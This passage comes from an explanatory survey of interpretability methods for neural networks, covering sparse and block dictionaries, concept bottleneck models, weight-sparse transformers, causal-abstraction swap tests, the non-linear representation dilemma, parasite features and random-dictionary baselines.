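Correlated concepts hurt both grouping methods but not the blocks. Still, some curves were split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete, raised the share of well-recovered curves from 77% to 90%. The opposite error also occurred, with as many as three straight features sharing one three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent this by mixing blocks of different sizes, but training never sorted the features into blocks of the right size, so the choice of block size is itself an assumption.

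### Dictionaries for hierarchies

Costa and colleagues changed the encoder to represent concepts that form a tree, such as "animal" with "dog" and "cat" below it. Earlier work had suggested that concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, while those at the same level can have overlapping ones. A standard encoder detects all concepts at once, so those with overlapping directions interfere with each other.

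Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the element with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that element's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). The dot products are 0.8 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", so matching pursuit selects "cat" first. Subtracting it leaves a remainder of zero, so "dog" is not selected. Because each choice depends on the previous ones, the method can find some features that no single linear reading would detect. It would not decode every non-linear code. In an onion code that stores A, B, A as (1.16, 0.4), it would subtract the whole 1.16 at once, without showing that A occurs twice.

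Costa and colleagues tested a matching pursuit autoencoder on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed child concepts with their parents. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, as long as the siblings did not overlap too much. In four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active elements. Costa and colleagues don't present it as a generally better autoencoder, since it assumes a step-by-step structure that many concepts may not have.

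### Probes for a function over a space

All these dictionaries work without labels. If researchers already know which values a concept can take, they can fit a probe to the whole range. Yocum and colleagues developed linear field probing for what they call feature fields, which assign a number to every point of a space. An example is a belief about where an object is, which gives a probability to each location. The probe has one vector w(p) for each point p and reads the field's value there as

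f(p) = w(p)·h

The vectors form a copy of the space inside activation space. Yocum and colleagues proved that the geometry of this copy determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. For instance, if the vectors for the angles of a circle are w(θ) = u cos θ + v sin θ, then every function they can represent linearly has the form a cos θ + b sin θ. Such a function has one peak and one trough, so the network could not use this code to represent a belief that an object is in one of two opposite places. Adding directions that vary with 2θ would make that possible.

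The method still depends on the researcher choosing the right space. Researchers can check that choice by looking for the four properties listed in *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, such as the smoothly changing directions that Sarfati and colleagues found for the mean of a list of numbers. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* instead compares how well several candidate shapes fit the same activations. For concepts of time, it found circles, lines and clusters, depending on the feature.

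### Training for separate factors and named concepts

Researchers can also shape a representation during training. Those working on disentangled representations tried to do this without labels. A network compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the images from it, while a penalty pushes the numbers to vary independently. Researchers hope that one number will represent size, another brightness, and so on. With a strong penalty, the numbers retain less detail about each image, so the reconstructions get worse.

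In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone is not enough to identify the right factors. Suppose size a and brightness b are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. A network that stores the mixtures can undo the mixing before it draws the image, so it produces the same images as a network that stores size and brightness. No one can tell from the images alone which network stores the right factors. The theorem extends this to other distributions of independent factors.

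Sparsity is one way around the theorem. If a and b are usually zero, an input with a = 1 and b = 0 has one non-zero number in the original coordinates but two after mixing, so a sparsity penalty favours the original coordinates. A sparse autoencoder can therefore sometimes find the right directions without labels, but only when the underlying variables are in fact usually zero.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use labels. One part of the model predicts a list of named concepts from the input, such as wing colour and beak shape, and another part predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

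P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) P(c | x)

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, explain why this helps. They define a model as interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its output into the person's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. Checking this for every image of 100 black or white pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, while checking it for every combination of five yes-or-no concepts takes only 32. Checking the concepts instead of the pixels is valid if the concepts contain all the information the task needs and if each label applies to the same objects for the person as for the model.

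Someone has to choose and label the concepts, and the model is less accurate if they leave out an important one. Barbiero and colleagues say that interpretable models now perform about as well as ordinary networks, but this depends on having suitable concepts. Graded scores can also undermine the second condition, because the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 for "red wing" might carry information about something else.

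### Weight-sparse transformers

A more recent approach trains networks with sparse connections, without specifying in advance which concepts they should represent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. This sparsity limits each neuron to reading from and writing to a few coordinates of the residual stream. It also gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream's coordinates would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

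The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with the same overall performance. The main steps for closing a string were easy to follow. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the string.

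Understanding a circuit also let researchers predict its failures. One model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread across units that each had several functions.

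In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many single weights a person could understand. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should repair most of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should repair little. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the story model and 0.4% in Pythia 70M. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes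 this test.

### What extraction and training guarantee

Training can guarantee properties that extraction can only look for, but these are properties of structure, and meaning needs separate evidence in every case:

| Method | Guaranteed by design | Still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A sparse description in terms of directions | That the network uses these directions |
| Block-sparse dictionary | A description in terms of a few subspaces | That each subspace holds one concept |
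| Concept bottleneck | The answer depends only on the concept scores | That the scores mean what their labels say |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Few connections between units | That the units and connections have simple meanings |

Extraction works on the models people already use and doesn't reduce their performance, whereas a guarantee about a specially trained model covers only that model. Gao and colleagues tried to combine extraction and training by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.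 The researchers call these results preliminary, and both experiments used dense models with only four layers.

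## How a proposed reading of a representation is justified

Two programs can give the same answers by different methods. To check whether ten whole numbers between 1 and 10 include every number in that range, one program might sort them and another might look for duplicates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. A claim about what a representation encodes is about intermediate steps, so matching outputs can't establish it.

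The most demanding test in current use comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Researchers propose a small algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network's activations, and check whether changing one of those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

To add 27 and 64 on paper, we add the ones digits to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. An algorithm that works this way has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for this sum and 0 for 18 + 11. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but replace its carry with the 0 from 18 + 11, the answer changes from 91 to 81.

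*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the matching experiment on a network. Researchers run the network on 27 + 64 (the base) and on 18 + 11 (the source). They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. If it outputs 81, its behavior matches the algorithm. A different output would suggest that the copied part holds a different variable. For example, if that part held the whole sum of the ones digits, 9 instead of 11, the network would output 80 + 9 = 89.

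The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such swaps agree for every pair of inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable to have its own separate part of the network. A successful swap is evidence of both information and use in Harding's sense, because the copied part must carry information about the variable and affect the output.

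### Distributed alignment search

The simplest approach is to match each variable to a few neurons, but this fails if the network stores variables along other directions. Suppose a network stores the sum of the tens digits along (0.6, 0.8) and the carry along (−0.8, 0.6), and keeps the ones digit elsewhere. For 27 + 64, the two values are 8 and 1, so the activation is

8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (4, 7)

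For 18 + 11, the tens sum is 2 and the carry is 0, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Copying the second neuron's value into the first activation gives (4, 1.6), which later layers would read as a tens sum of 3.7 and a carry of −2.2. Rotating the activations first, so that the two directions become the axes, turns them into (8, 1) and (2, 0). Copying the second coordinate then gives (8, 0), which rotates back to (4.8, 6.4), and the network answers 81.

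Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns the rotation. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the activation after the swap is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ Rh_b + m ⊙ Rh_s]

Here R is the rotation and Rᵀ undoes it. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate that should hold the variable and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Researchers choose m in advance, keep the network's weights fixed and adjust R by gradient descent to minimise

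−Σ log p(y | h′)

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and y is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. They then test the rotation on new pairs. The share of swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find a separate group of neurons for each result, and could separate the two results only after rotating the network's representation. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted alignment maps, such as rotations.

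### The non-linear dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that no choice of this class is satisfactory. The argument has four steps:

1. A rotation can isolate a variable only if the network stores it in a flat subspace.
2. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and some networks store concepts in other ways.
3. To avoid missing such concepts, researchers have to allow non-linear maps.
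4. If they allow every reversible map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm, so a match is no longer evidence of anything.

The second step is weaker for language models than for networks in general. Sutter and colleagues cite circles of weekdays and helices of numbers as evidence for it, but a rotation can isolate both. The onion code of small recurrent networks is a better example. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. Still, a failed search over rotations doesn't by itself show whether the variable is absent or encoded non-linearly.

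The fourth step is a theorem. It assumes:

- Countable inputs: one could number all possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No lost information: in every layer, different inputs have different activations.
- Reachable outputs: in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- Enough room: the network can hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
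- Correct answers: the network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore rounding. The condition that outputs be reachable can fail in theory, but it seems to hold in practice, even for models with large vocabularies.

The carry example shows why the theorem holds. Because the activation for 27 + 64 differs from the activation for any other sum, a map can rewrite it as "carry 1, question 27 + 64", even if the network never computes a carry. The swap changes this to "carry 0, question 27 + 64". No real input has this combination, so the map can assign it any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer 81. The carry comes from the map, which contains a complete addition table. A look-up table can give any representation a tree reconstruction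 error of zero because it is similarly unrestricted.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps and compared them with rotations. On the task with two pairs of objects, the accuracy of rotations fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests that the intermediate results are easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the small network still had its random initial weights. Accuracy for one algorithm, which first copies the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

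They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps could match the algorithm to every model. When the weights were random, the match was perfect at every size. An untrained model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution.

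### Restricting the map

One reply is to limit the map's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. Maps with one or two layers eventually became perfect too, so the complexity needed for a match fell as the model learned. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't establish how complex a map researchers should allow. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear map here but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers faced the same trade-off with powerful probes, and control tasks never fully resolved it.

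Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test sentences was low. A map that only stores particular cases would fail this way. However, the maps for untrained models had already passed the usual test on new sentences, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some relevant way, such as the names they use. A failure can also mean the map had too little training data. The requirement is most informative when it is used to compare a trained network with an untrained one. The trained network's map should succeed on new names where an equally complex map for the untrained network fails.

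Researchers can also state in advance how they expect the network to encode the variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise think researchers must weigh accuracy against complexity. But if researchers chose a linear map because they assumed a linear encoding, a successful match is at best weak evidence that the encoding is linear. Geiger and colleagues think the class of maps should depend on what we want from the explanation, above all prediction and generalisation.

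### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* begins with a thought experiment about a language model that uses singular verbs with singular subjects. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman, but has no connections to later layers. Another direction controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5).

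Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with the man as the base and the woman as the source, adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". This makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the added neuron affects nothing. Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight enough groups along the separating direction, and that a suitable rotation can also exist under stricter conditions.

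They found parasite features in real models too. In Pythia 1B, they learned a map under which gender controlled verb number. The carry is a more worrying case, because researchers had seriously proposed it as a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, yet rotations had failed to isolate a carry. Sutter and colleagues added a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps then worked well. Three findings suggest that the match was false:

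- Removing the plane that the map had found left the model 98.8% accurate at addition, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.1% after removing random planes.
- Within the plane, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, where the model does use the number of the subject, the two directions could line up.
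- The same separation between sums could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

The first finding is not conclusive alone, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removed one. Together, the findings make it unlikely that the model uses this plane to carry.

An earlier dispute concerned a special case in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called swaps that combine such directions an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* avoids this objection by calling a swap faulty when the network does not normally connect the two directions. But Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions are independent, so identifying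 a faulty swap still requires judgement.

### Random dictionaries

A score is informative only if it is higher than the score the same method gets by chance. The baseline is an untrained network for a swap test, random subspaces of the same size for a subspace, and random vectors for the angles between concept directions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders with random dictionaries. It first tests autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the TopK kind recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost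 none. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. The test may be harder than using a real model's activations in one respect, because 20 active features in only 100 dimensions interfere heavily.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their parts random. In one version, the dictionary elements were fixed random vectors. In another, training could change the elements, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each element. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12, with 160 elements active on average:

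| Version | Variation explained | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Elements kept near random vectors | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random elements | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept probing measures how well the single best element predicts a concept, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether an edit can, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French. Automated descriptions scored 0.88 when the elements had to stay near random vectors, almost as high as the 0.90 for full training, but the test was easy because it used random text as the inactive examples.

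Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. Across two models, three layers and several versions, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for concept probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The version that did best at editing was also far from random, because training could change its vectors a great deal. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

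The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. By that standard, fixed random elements achieved very little at layer 12. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't be used to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there. The probing results are harder to dismiss, since a dictionary of random vectors came within 0.03 of a trained one. With over 70,000 elements to choose from, some will predict a given concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and the results support that narrower conclusion.

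### Conclusions beyond the tested inputs

Even a genuine match covers only the inputs that researchers tried. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to separate what a study has shown from what it would need further evidence to show. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Question | What a positive result supports | What needs more evidence |
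|---|---|---|
| Association: do the activations predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will also work against new ways of evading safeguards |
| Counterfactual: would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

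Swap accuracy averages the results of interventions over a set of input pairs, so it can hide large differences between contexts, such as those Hoang and colleagues found for dictionary elements. To apply a result to new inputs, researchers need a reason to think the network processes them in the same way. For example, high swap accuracy on two-digit sums would not show how the model adds three-digit numbers.

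The counterfactual question is easier to answer for networks than for most other systems, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with a changed activation. It is difficult to show that the change corresponds only to the intended concept. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate a representation of sentiment from one of topic. Researchers need inputs in which one varies without the other.

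### When two explanations count as the same

Several algorithms can pass the same swap tests. For the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm computes a separate result for each pair, and another computes a result only for the left pair and does the rest in one step. Both can fit the same network, because the second is a less detailed description of the same computation.

Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly, but under this description the network never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that to say the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well.

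Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for when two explanations are the same: every network that implements one must also implement the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate this from samples. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Then they ask whether a network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network, and do the same in the other direction. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

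1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks work differently, the answer is always yes, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If their activations are indistinguishable by this measure, the answer is yes about half the time, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. Researchers can calculate the score without knowing which algorithm either network uses.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers that check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguish them. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

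They also used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

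This method also depends on an assumption about encoding, because it measures similarity with linear maps. Two networks could use the same variables but store them differently, one along separate directions and the other in an onion code, and might then get a low similarity score.
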